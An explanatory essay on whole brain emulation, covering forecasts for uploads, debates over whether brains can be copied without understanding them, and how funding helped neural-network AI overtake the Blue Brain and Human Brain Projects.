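In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and presented it as an emulated brain controlling a body. The demonstration joined Shiu's model to an existing virtual body. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of the work of controlling each step. Shiu's model leaves it out, so other software had to turn a few signals from the brain model into leg movements.

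The Eon fly also falls well short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation. It has a real connectome, but their definition also requires neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical signals, and synapses that change, grow and disappear. By their standard, nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain.

The mouse and human models are further behind. For the 86-billion-neuron simulation, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of the lead scientist's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual neurons, so the simulation is a test of computing rather than a copy of his brain.

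### When might the first upload arrive?

Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model gave a median date of 2064 for brain emulation, assuming it is possible at all. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and take about another ten. With older data on computing power, the median was 2059. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because researchers have since learned a good deal about scanning.

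In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation was only about 40 per cent. These are informed opinions rather than calculations, and few neuroscientists have worked on scanning a whole brain. The respondents may also have assumed that their field would get its usual funding.

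Schons thinks a well-funded programme could produce an accurate emulation of an insect or a larval fish in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He bases these dates on trends in the technology and conversations with dozens of experts, and calls them optimistic. He says the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

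The human estimate also assumes that scanning will get much cheaper. Schons calculates that at current equipment prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation.

There are two more reasons to be careful with Schons's dates. First, he expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic and an upload of a particular person would come later. Second, his $100 million budget for an insect leaves out some of the hardest work. It gives figures for connectomes, recordings and a virtual body, but question marks for any extra experiments on how connections grow and disappear and how chemical signals interact. He covers part of this work under other headings and says he can't guess the cost of the rest.

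This makes the late 2040s a reasonable date for an ambitious programme if nearly everything goes well, but too early as a central forecast for an upload. The neuroscientists' forecast of 2125 may be too late if AI greatly speeds up research. Schons expects AI to help a lot with some steps, such as tracing neurons, but doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much, because preparing tissue and running experiments will still take time.

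### Money, knowledge and time

Some of the delay comes from doing the work in sequence. Scanning destroys the brain, so it would be reckless to scan a person before the method had worked on a mouse, and researchers may want to try a monkey too. Schons's lowest estimates are three years for an insect emulation and five for a mouse connectome. If one followed the other, work on a human brain would not begin for eight years. Researchers could save some of that time by running the projects side by side, but they would risk building an expensive scanner that missed an important molecule.

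The LessWrong writer considers an extreme case in which AI far more capable than people does all the planning and analysis. Even then, he thinks growing neurons, testing on mice and scanning a human brain would take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

The table gives the main limit on each step. Most steps have more than one limit, and progress could change which is the main one. For example, money would become the main limit on correcting traced neurons if software could do it reliably.

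| Obstacle | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging a whole human brain | Money | More microscopes can work on more blocks at once |
| Tracing and correcting the neurons | Knowledge | At today's accuracy, checking would cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Choosing which molecules to label | Knowledge | Nobody has shown which ones an accurate model needs |
| Modelling fast signalling | Money | The basic equations exist, but researchers need far more measurements |
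| Predicting activity from structure | Knowledge | Nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain |
| Finding the update rules | Knowledge | Researchers don't know what form the rules take or how many measurements would reveal them |
| Testing the method on smaller brains | Serial work | Each species is a test of the method for the next |
| Checking that an upload stays the same person | Serial work | Slow changes in memory and personality take months to appear |
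| Running the upload | Money | Enough chips exist, but they are very expensive to rent |

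## Can a brain be copied without first learning how to build other AI?

Before scientists can upload anyone, they mostly still need to learn how the brain's parts work, including how synapses grow stronger. Supporters of uploads have long argued that scientists won't need to learn much else. If the supporters are right, engineers could copy a mind before anyone understood how to design one, and uploads would avoid the problem that Hanson expected to delay all other AI.

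### The case for copying

The argument draws on Hanson and on Sandberg and Bostrom, and has four premises:

- Nobody knows how to design a mind, and nobody is close to finding out.
- A brain's abilities come from the way its cells affect one another, so accurate models of the cells, wired together as in the brain, would have the same abilities.
- Scientists can learn how each type of cell behaves without learning how the cells together produce thought.
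- Scanning a brain and running the model are enormous tasks, but engineers can tackle them by extending methods they already have.

Hanson's evidence that nobody was close to human-level AI came partly from AI researchers. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked those with at least 20 years in the field how far it had moved towards human-level abilities in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, getting all the way would take 200 to 400 years (20/0.10 to 20/0.05). That would leave plenty of time for uploads to arrive first, even if they took until 2125, as the median neuroscientist expects.

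The idea that copying a brain needs little understanding rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between knowing how a piece of the brain is organised and responds to signals, and knowing why it is organised that way. For example, rhythmic firing across groups of neurons may help the brain combine separate features of an object into one perception. A modeller doesn't have to know whether this is true. If the rhythms result from the cells and their connections, an accurate model will produce them anyway. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

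Hanson's comparison with porting software best fits an emulator, a program that lets one computer behave like another. An emulator for a 1980s Nintendo console only has to reproduce a processor with 56 basic instructions and a few other chips to run hundreds of games.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers need some understanding of what the brain is doing to decide which data to collect and to check whether a model works. How much they need depends on how detailed the model is. A model made of whole brain regions would need little computing power, but somebody would have to know what each region computes, which is close to knowing how to build a mind. A model made of atoms would require knowing only physics, but no foreseeable computer could run it. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop guessed that the right level was somewhere between individual firing neurons and the concentrations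 of chemicals inside them. Two thought the first models might need far more detail, including the states of protein complexes.

Emulation then depends on whether a model can safely ignore what happens below the chosen level. Engineers can predict the beam of a laser without following each atom, and programmers can ignore the currents in a chip because only the ones and zeros matter. In turbulent water, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a forecaster who leaves out the small eddies soon gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation won't work if the brain is like turbulent water in this respect.

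Hanson thinks the brain is more like the chip because it evolved to process signals. Evolution should have made it do so reliably, which means keeping the signals fairly separate from the rest of the cell's chemistry. He points out that engineers have already made artificial ears and eyes that work. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, gives a similar example in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). Ted Berger and his colleagues have been developing an artificial hippocampus to replace a part of the brain that helps form memories. Koene takes their work as evidence that reproducing the timing and pattern of neurons' firing may often be enough.

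These devices are encouraging, but each one works inside a living brain. A cochlear implant uses about 20 electrodes to do the work of some 3,500 sensory cells, and people can understand speech through it partly because their brains learn to interpret the crude signal. An upload would have no living brain to make up for its badly modelled parts. Hanson's argument is also mainly about whether emulation is possible. He thought scientists would understand the signals of individual brain cells "within a millennium at the most", so other AI could still arrive centuries earlier.

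### Is the emulator the hard part?

Tyler thinks the comparison with software is misleading. Writing an emulator makes sense because a console is much simpler than the hundreds of games written for it. If the emulator were harder to write than the games, programmers would do better to rewrite the games. Tyler argues that most of a brain's complexity is in its small parts, which an emulator has to reproduce. The larger structure mostly organises itself as those parts interact with one another and with the world. He adds that the brain has no clean division between hardware and software, since learning something changes the brain itself, while playing a game doesn't change the console's processor.

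If complexity means the amount of information, Tyler is probably wrong. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. That includes any evolved rules for neurons, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. By the LessWrong estimate, the state of one person's synapses takes up at least a petabyte, more than a million times as much. So nearly all the information is in the part that engineers would copy.

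Tyler's argument is stronger if complexity means difficulty. A microscope can record a trillion synapses by repeating the same procedure, but scientists have to discover each rule, and they can't get the rules directly from the genome. An emulator might be a fairly short program and still take a century to write.

### Eight examples from real brains

Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the more detailed objection in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He contrasts two programs that might run an upload. The first is a gigantic list of numbered neurons, each with its type and connections, which nobody could read. The second looks like ordinary AI software, with named parts such as a "value function", and engineers load a person's memories into it from a scan. Hanson's argument requires the first program. Byrnes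 thinks only the second has a good chance of working, and writing it would require engineers to understand how the brain thinks and learns.

One of his examples is breastfeeding. When a baby suckles, a group of neurons in the mother's brain fires in unison every few minutes and releases a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes the milk flow. Someone who knows what the neurons are for could write a program that produces a pulse every few minutes. But neuroscientists needed about 20 years to explain how the cells produce the pulses, even though they knew what they were looking for and the cells were unusually easy to study. In the model they published in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A modeller who assumed these were ordinary neurons would have left out this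 mechanism.

In another example, an animal that eats something new and becomes sick a few hours later learns to avoid the food. The new taste starts two chemical processes in one part of the brain, which last about three hours and eight hours and seem to keep a record of the meal until the sickness comes. Two otherwise identical neurons might therefore respond differently to the same signal because one animal had eaten something new five hours earlier. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the past few seconds couldn't make sense of the data. Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes help people return to an idea they had that morning, an ability most people would miss more in an upload than learning to avoid a food.

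Some of Byrnes's other examples suggest that the brain has many kinds of parts to model. Certain connections in the thalamus involve three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals from what is normally the receiving end. Neurons can store information by changing which genes are active. Many receptors start a chain of reactions that can change almost anything about the cell, over almost any period, instead of immediately opening a channel for charged atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known chemicals that modify the brain's signals, expected scientists to find about 50 more, and thought a model would probably need all of them. Byrnes concludes that there may be as many kinds of parts to study as there are functions to understand, in which case modelling the parts would not save work.

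Both sides of the argument cite the circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed it among the few circuits for which modellers had come close to the complexity of the real thing. Byrnes quotes a claim from a history of neuroscience, which he says he hasn't checked, that decades of work have still not fully explained how the circuit functions. Both may be right, because a model can include a great deal of realistic detail and still not show how the animal's behaviour comes about. Hanson's argument only requires the model to reproduce the behaviour. Still, the decades that several laboratories have spent on 30 neurons are a reason to doubt that copying the 86 billion in a human brain will be easy.

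I think the strongest part of Byrnes's case is about finding mistakes.

Suppose a model of a brain circuit lacks three chemical signals, out of 200 candidates, and works only when all three are present. Adding candidates one at a time won't help. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three from 200, and the modeller may not know how many are missing. Someone who understood what the circuit was for could make a much better guess. In practice the search should be easier than this, because a partial repair will often improve the model a little, and researchers can test small pieces against recordings from real tissue.

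### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter argued that understanding each piece of a brain, but not the whole, is enough to copy it. The commenter also distrusted programs built from someone's theory of the brain, because the theory might leave something out. That worry is fair, but a model built from cells can also leave things out, as the breastfeeding example illustrates.

Another reader described an approach that a workshop group had called "Lo-Fi Uploading". They agreed with Byrnes that modelling every detail would take far too many resources, and proposed skipping most of the neuroscience. Researchers would use a laboratory full of cameras and sensors to record everything that some mice did, and train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. With enough data, the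 second network might be able to turn a new scan into a working copy.

A neural network trained to behave like a mouse might be convincing, but it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because it need not work as the mouse's brain does. Copying a person this way also would not avoid the need for other AI, because anyone who could train a network to behave like a whole person would already have very capable neural-network AI.

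A third reader took the worm *C. elegans* as a sign that human uploads were far off. Byrnes replied that David Dalrymple, a researcher who had worked on uploading the worm, was still hopeful about a large human project, so the worm's history couldn't be decisive. He also stressed that both camps want to start by mapping a human brain in as much detail as possible. Their disagreement matters only after that step, but it strongly affects which technology they expect to arrive first. If uploading requires understanding how the brain learns, by the time engineers can make an upload, they can probably also build a brain-inspired AI.

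Byrnes dislikes this conclusion. He would prefer an upload that nobody could understand, because it would be hard to turn into something more powerful and less human. He guesses that a period with uploads but no other brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most.

### Does money for uploads bring other AI sooner?

Brain-inspired AI requires less knowledge of the brain than an upload does. A developer who finds a useful principle in how the cortex learns can fill the gaps with ordinary software, while someone making an upload has to find out what the brain does there. A donor who funds research on uploads may therefore be funding brain-inspired AI.

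Shulman raised this problem in a LessWrong comment in 2010, though he thought uploads would probably be safer to have first. He credited the idea to people such as Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. If they were right, Shulman wrote, faster brain scanning would mainly bring AI sooner and make it more like the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had already conceded part of the point in 2008. They thought high-level understanding of the brain could probably be used to build AI, and that a good model of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system.

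Bostrom later described technologies like these as coupled, meaning that work on one tends to lead to the other. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch and would lack an upload's human values. Someone who thinks uploads are the safest route might still do better to support AI designed from scratch, because a push for uploads could produce brain-inspired AI instead.

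Eth thought donors could reduce the problem by choosing carefully what to fund. Brain-inspired AI needs general principles, while uploads need details, so he favoured tools that reveal details. He chose nanoscale probes, tiny devices not yet built that would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He doubted that researchers could learn enough from dead, sliced brains and neurons in a dish.

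Such probes would also help brain-inspired AI, but Eth argued that they could still improve the odds for uploads. Suppose, with invented figures, that brain-inspired AI is 40 years away, uploads are 45 and AI designed from scratch is 60. If the probes bring brain-inspired AI five years closer and uploads twelve years closer, uploads arrive first, in 33 years rather than 35. The order changes because the two brain-based technologies start close together and well ahead of the third. If neural-network AI is ten years away, the same probes have no effect on which technology comes first.

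Others have suggested paying for scanners but not for better models of neurons. Byrnes thinks this would give AI developers little help, because a wiring diagram mostly records what one brain has learned and contains much less information about how it learned. A LessWrong commenter disagreed in 2020, arguing that developers could train neural networks to imitate the activity and connections of real brains, much as they train them to imitate text. The commenter also asked what people would do with such expensive data, if not improve AI, in the decades between the first scanned insect and the first scanned human. Even if Byrnes is right, a donor who pays only for scanners leaves someone else to discover the update rules, which are the larger obstacle and the discovery most likely to interest AI developers.

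### How large is the spillover?

The Effective Altruism Forum essay against emulation research gives the most pessimistic answer. Its author thinks solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because keeping the partial results from AI companies for years would be very difficult. The author also objects to filling gaps in a brain model with machine learning, because this adds abilities that didn't come from a human and so weakens the reason for wanting an upload.

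The LessWrong writer who estimated the cost of running an upload tried to put a number on the effect. The calculation multiplies two shares. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of current progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on the kind of neuroscience that might be relevant. So the money would add

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021

of a year's progress, which is about 18 hours. With lower and higher guesses for both shares, the answer ranges from about four hours to four days.

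The 3 per cent is a judgement based partly on history. Of 20 important ideas in neural-network AI, the writer thinks neuroscience directly caused only two, the artificial neural network and a 1989 design for processing images. Spending also suggests a small share, since the relevant neuroscience gets only about 2 per cent as much money as AI research. The writer chose 3 per cent as an average, although the single most likely value was zero. A separate calculation considers the possibility that today's methods stall and the missing idea is found by studying the brain. If each decade brought a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that saved five years, neuroscience would save an average of one year per decade, or 10 per cent. The high estimate also uses 10 per cent.

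These two views conflict less than they seem to. The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. If so, the past is a poor guide to what would happen if a project began to succeed. The LessWrong estimate is more convincing for an ordinary $100 million grant, most of which would probably pay for microscopes, staff and modest results. The essay is more relevant to a programme big enough to have a real chance of producing an upload.

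Even the LessWrong method gives a significant effect for such a programme. If $100 million brings AI forward by 18 hours, $50 billion would bring it forward by a little over a year. This multiplication is crude because it ignores diminishing returns, which would make the effect smaller, and the possibility of a major discovery, which would make it larger. But a year can matter in a close race. In the earlier example with eight years of serial work, moving AI from ten years away to nine doubled the speed-up that uploads needed.

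### Birds and aeroplanes

Tyler argues more broadly that engineers rarely copy nature in detail. They didn't learn to fly by scanning birds, submarines don't closely resemble fish, and solar panels are not much like leaves. He thinks it would be strange if thinking machines were the exception, and that once other machines could think, few people would bother with emulation, just as few people build aeroplanes with flapping wings.

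The history of flight fits his argument fairly well. Around 1800 George Cayley, an English engineer, separated the problem of staying up from that of moving forward, though a bird uses its wings for both. Otto Lilienthal based his gliders on his research into birds' wings, and Wilbur Wright noticed that birds kept their balance by twisting their wing tips. But the pioneers were looking for principles, as developers of brain-inspired AI do. A close imitation of a bird was also possible, but it came much later and flew much worse. In 2010 a Canadian team flew a human-powered machine with flapping wings for about 19 seconds.

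Tyler's list leaves out cases in which copying nature did work. In 1978 researchers got bacteria to make human insulin by giving them DNA that encoded the human protein, so they didn't have to design a new hormone. But bacteria and human cells read DNA in nearly the same way, so the equivalent of the emulator already existed. No machine can yet run a brain, so someone would have to build one that could.

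Defenders of uploads also reply that people explain what they mean by intelligence partly by pointing to human beings, whereas a flying machine only has to carry people through the air and needn't resemble a bird. An upload of a capable person would have the right kind of intelligence even if nobody could say what that was, while the designer of any other AI would first have to work out what to aim for.

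This reply was stronger when designers had no good way to specify the goal. They can now specify it with examples of human work, ratings from human judges and tests of human skills, without examining anyone's brain. A machine can also match people's results without using their methods, as a pocket calculator does. The reply still holds when the goal is to copy a particular person's mind. A daughter who wants her father's mind to continue won't accept a different mind that is better at his job, so Tyler's comparison with aeroplanes is irrelevant to her.

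### What neural networks did to the arguments

People still don't know how to design a mind by hand, but this no longer favours uploads, because training a neural network also avoids the problem and requires less knowledge than copying a brain. Both methods need a rule for changing the strengths of connections. People making an upload have to discover the rule that evolution arrived at, in cells they can barely observe, while AI developers can choose any rule that works, try it on a computer and change it the next day. The estimates of 200 to 400 years that Hanson collected now look far too long, since they were based on progress continuing at its old pace.

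The other premises in the case for copying are mostly unaffected. A chatbot's ability to write a contract is not evidence about whether a brain model can leave out the proteins in a synapse. Hanson may be right that scientists can copy a brain without understanding all of it, but developers no longer need that understanding to build other AI either.

Tyler was right to expect other AI to lead. He granted that an upload would arrive already educated, but said this would matter little if a machine could learn quickly from data on the internet, a remark that has held up especially well. He was less right about engineering. The builders of aeroplanes had a useful theory of how wings work, but AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence. They also rely heavily on imitating people, though they copy what people write rather than the cells that produce the writing. Modern AI is therefore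 a weaker example of engineering without copying nature than the aeroplane is.

Byrnes's eight examples are still just as much of a problem for uploads, but how much they matter for the race depends on a separate prediction. He doesn't expect large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to develop into AI that can do groundbreaking science, and thinks this will take a different, more brain-like method. If he is right, understanding the brain may still decide which comes first, and spillover from research on uploads could be large. If he is wrong, his examples help explain why uploads are late, but AI developers can win without learning anything more about the brain.

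AI research may help uploading more than uploading research helps AI. Neural networks already trace neurons in brain scans, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. They also thought that some of the scientific and economic reasons for making an upload would disappear once such AI existed. The technology that does most to make uploads possible may therefore be powerful AI, which would have been built first.

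## Did money and enthusiasm put neural networks ahead of brain emulation?

Neural-network AI now attracts far more money than brain emulation, so a supporter of uploads might say it leads because of the money. The order of events partly tests this claim. If funding put neural networks ahead, the large sums should have come before the important results. If the money came afterwards, investors were mostly backing something that already worked.

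### The lean years

The US Navy was an enthusiastic sponsor of neural networks as early as the 1950s. It paid for the perceptron, a simple network that learned to tell patterns apart, and in 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious one day. The perceptron could do very little, and most of the funding was gone by the early 1970s.

In the 1980s governments spent heavily on AI, but mostly on other methods. Japan put about $400 million into its Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logical reasoning. The American military research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. Neither produced the thinking machines its planners had hoped for. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method developers still rely on to adjust a network's connections,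 but computers were then too slow to do much with it.

Hinton moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987 and got support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a largely public research funder. He and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural networks in 2004 (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*), which cost about $10 million over ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who all became leading figures in AI, and Sebastian Seung, who became a leading mapper of brain wiring. They wanted both to find out how the brain learns and to build machines that learn in similar ways, so in 2004 neural networks and brain emulation still shared a budget.

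Here the money did come before the results, and it went to people few others would fund. Sandusky's article is CIFAR's own account and naturally gives CIFAR a lot of credit, but Hinton does too. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) quotes him as saying that without CIFAR "I would never have moved here". But a Swiss group outside the programme was also making neural networks work, and in 2011 its network beat human volunteers in a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The Canadian money may have helped neural networks succeed sooner, and it helps to explain why so much of that success happened in Toronto, but they would probably have succeeded somewhere else soon afterwards.

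### Two gaming chips

Neural networks got their computing power from chips made for video games. A graphics chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, which games need to draw a scene and neural networks happen to need too. By 2012 Nvidia, the leading maker, was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, and its customers were mostly gamers. In 2007 it had released software that made the chips much easier to use for scientific work.

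The data came from the web, where Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had collected millions of photographs and paid people small sums to label them. From 2010 researchers competed to write programs that could recognise what was in the pictures.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. Each program had five guesses per picture, and AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3 per cent of pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

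The $1,000 isn't the full cost of the result. Gamers had paid for the chips' development, and millions of people had put their photographs online for free. A great deal of money had helped remove the main obstacle, but hardly anyone had spent it with neural networks in mind.

Graphics chips also weren't the only way to train large neural networks. A few months earlier, Google researchers had trained one on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and it had learned to detect cats in images from YouTube videos. Without gamers' demand for better graphics, neural networks might have succeeded later and in richer laboratories, but a company with Google's budget could still have made them work.

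### The investment that followed

The money going into neural networks rose quickly after 2012. Google bought DNNresearch, the company Hinton had set up with his two students, in March 2013. Canada's government announced a national AI strategy in 2017. By then, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, American companies had been hiring away the country's researchers. Some of the amounts below come from press reports that the companies never confirmed.

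| Year | Money | What the backers had already seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | CIFAR programme, about $10 million over ten years | A promising theory and a few modest successes |
| 2013 | Google buys DNNresearch for a reported $44 million | AlexNet's victory the year before |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for a reported £400 million | A program that taught itself to play Atari games |
| 2017 | Canada's AI strategy, C$125 million | American companies competing for Canadian researchers |
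| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | GPT-2, which could write fairly coherent paragraphs |
| 2023 | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion more | ChatGPT and its millions of users |
| 2024 | Investors put $56 billion into generative AI | Products with paying customers |
| 2026 | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion by listing its shares | Billions of dollars in quarterly sales |

The 2024 figure was 92 per cent higher than the year before. It comes from the data company PitchBook and is cited in World Finance's *The race to build a mind*. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that spending on training large models was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending would multiply by about 80 in five years.

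In nearly every row, somebody had seen a striking result before paying. But money was also producing the next result. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took more than half a million times as much arithmetic to train as AlexNet. Better chips account for only a small part of that increase. Companies also bought far more chips and ran them for longer. They had to pay before they knew how good the model would be, but they had some reason for confidence, because researchers had found that larger networks trained on more data improved fairly predictably.

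Enthusiasm sometimes exceeded funding. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion when it began in 2015. The non-profit received only about $130 million in donations, but it still built GPT-2.

### A brain in a supercomputer

Emulation also had a champion in the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* describes how he persuaded the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to invest in an IBM supercomputer in 2005. He used it to start the Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate a small column of a rat's cortex, cell by cell. In a 2009 talk, he said that the whole human brain could be simulated within ten years.

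The film-maker Noah Hutton followed Blue Brain for a decade. In Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, he writes that about three years into filming, visitors could watch beautiful animations of simulated rat tissue, but there was little sign of progress towards a human brain. People at Blue Brain began to talk about a larger project that would finally have enough money. Markram received his large funding after Blue Brain had fallen behind schedule, whereas the neural-network researchers received theirs after a success.

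In 2015, Blue Brain eventually published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

The larger effort was the Human Brain Project. In 2009 the European Commission began a competition for "flagship" research projects, partly because it feared Europe was falling behind America in computing. Each winner would get at least €1 billion. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that a secret jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, chose the winners. Markram's proposal won in January 2013, and work started that October.

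The Commission never planned to pay the full billion itself. When the project came up for renewal in 2014, the plan was for about €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million a year that was supposed to come mostly from national governments. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project received €607 million over ten years, including €406 million from the European Union. An official assessment describes all €607 million as EU funding, but the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* states that this total includes contributions from partners. The EU therefore spent an average of about €41 million a year, roughly what Google reportedly paid in total for Hinton's three-person company.

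### The revolt and the reviews

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left the project. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project's approach was too narrow and its management poor, and they asked for a transparent review. If that proved impossible, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual scientists. They promised not to apply for the project's partnership funding unless the Commission acted on their recommendations. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

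A committee of 27 scientists then examined the dispute, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their March 2015 report called the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). The committee also found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and some of it went to their own projects. Markram also sat on every board that was supposed to advise him. A separate review for the Commission, by a panel whose names it kept secret, also demanded changes but was less blunt about the management.

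The project replaced its leaders, restored the research on cognition and concentrated on tools and data. It never simulated a whole human brain in the way Markram had promised, but it produced a detailed atlas of more than 200 brain areas, two large brain-inspired computing systems and more than 3,000 publications. It also built EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that thousands of researchers use. In a trial with 356 patients, French doctors are testing whether the project's computer models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures.

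Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) judged the project a success in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, the official review mentioned above. The project had exceeded nine of the 15 targets it set itself, but the targets it did best on counted the institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. Pipa and colleagues treated research infrastructure as the main objective, whereas Markram had told the public that he would build a brain. They also acknowledged that researchers were still at an early stage in connecting models of cells with behaviour. The project was therefore fairly productive as European neuroscience, but it failed to emulate a brain.

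### American money for maps

President Obama announced the American BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. Neuroscientists were sceptical of it too, but officials put it on hold and asked 15 leading brain researchers to spend a year working out what it should do. They decided it should develop better tools for measuring and stimulating brains. Many teams competed for grants, so the initiative didn't depend on one person's vision. The annual budget of its largest part, run by the National Institutes of Health, rose from $46 million in 2014 to $680 million in 2023, before Congress cut it sharply.

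Some of the money went to connectomes, which are maps of a brain's wiring. In 2023 the institutes awarded 11 grants, worth $150 million over five years, to develop ways of mapping whole mouse brains and parts of primate brains. One team plans to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2 per cent of a mouse's brain. An earlier programme, run by an American intelligence research agency, spent about $100 million mapping one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and the result is still the best mammal map of its size. The agency said it wanted to learn the brain's methods to improve machine learning. So a large share of the money that helped emulation was meant to improve AI.

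### Did anyone pay for an upload?

None of these programmes set out to copy a particular person. Markram (2012) wanted a digital brain that scientists could use to study autism and test drugs. He sometimes suggested that it might be conscious, but it would have combined data from many brains, so it would not have been an upload of any one person. The Human Brain Project's "digital twins" do represent individual patients, but not in enough detail to be uploads. An epilepsy twin combines a patient's medical scans with equations for the average activity of whole brain regions, which is far too coarse to contain the patient's memories.

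Uploading itself attracted only small ventures. Cogburn's *The Simulation That Failed* mentions Project 2045, a Russian venture named after its target year for uploads, and Nectome, a start-up that first advertised uploading and later turned to memory research. The Human Brain Project is therefore weak evidence about what money could do for uploads. Its leaders tried to build a simulation before anyone had the wiring diagram it needed, whereas a donor who wanted an upload could have started with the diagram.

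### Why neural networks pulled ahead

The dates don't fit well with the idea that money alone put neural networks ahead of brain emulation. Between 2004 and 2012, neural networks got very little money that was meant for them, while symbolic AI, the kind based on logic and hand-written rules, had received hundreds of millions in the 1980s and still lost. In January 2013, two months before Google bought DNNresearch, a wealthy sponsor tried to pick a winner and chose the simulated brain, but neural networks still beat it. Funding better explains later events. Without the billions that arrived after 2019, neural-network AI would still be ahead of emulation, but by much less.

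A second explanation is that neural networks were an easier problem, and investors noticed. They were certainly easier to test. Krizhevsky could train a network, try it on pictures it hadn't seen and know within a week whether his latest idea had helped. Markram had no such test. When Hutton showed an interest in Blue Brain's simulated activity, Seung asked him how he would know if it was wrong. Hutton admitted that he wouldn't, and Seung replied that nobody else would either. Seung's objection is a little too strong, since the later fly model made predictions that experimenters could check. But its makers had a wiring diagram and a few simple behaviours to compare it with, whereas Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex wasn't connected to any of the rat's behaviour.

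The Human Brain Project's sister flagship also supports this explanation. It received a similar promise of €1 billion in the same competition, to develop uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. It avoided similar trouble, and companies joined quickly. The comparison isn't perfect, because its managers shared power better than Markram did. But they also had an easier task, since graphene already existed and the remaining work was largely engineering.

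The third explanation is that neural networks produced things to sell along the way, while emulation didn't. This explains a lot, though sales mattered more at some stages than others. By the late 1990s, LeCun's networks were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States, but the field still went through lean years. After 2012, companies could use networks to improve speech recognition, search and advertising, which already had hundreds of millions of users. Such improvements were worth money at once, even if the networks were nowhere near human level.

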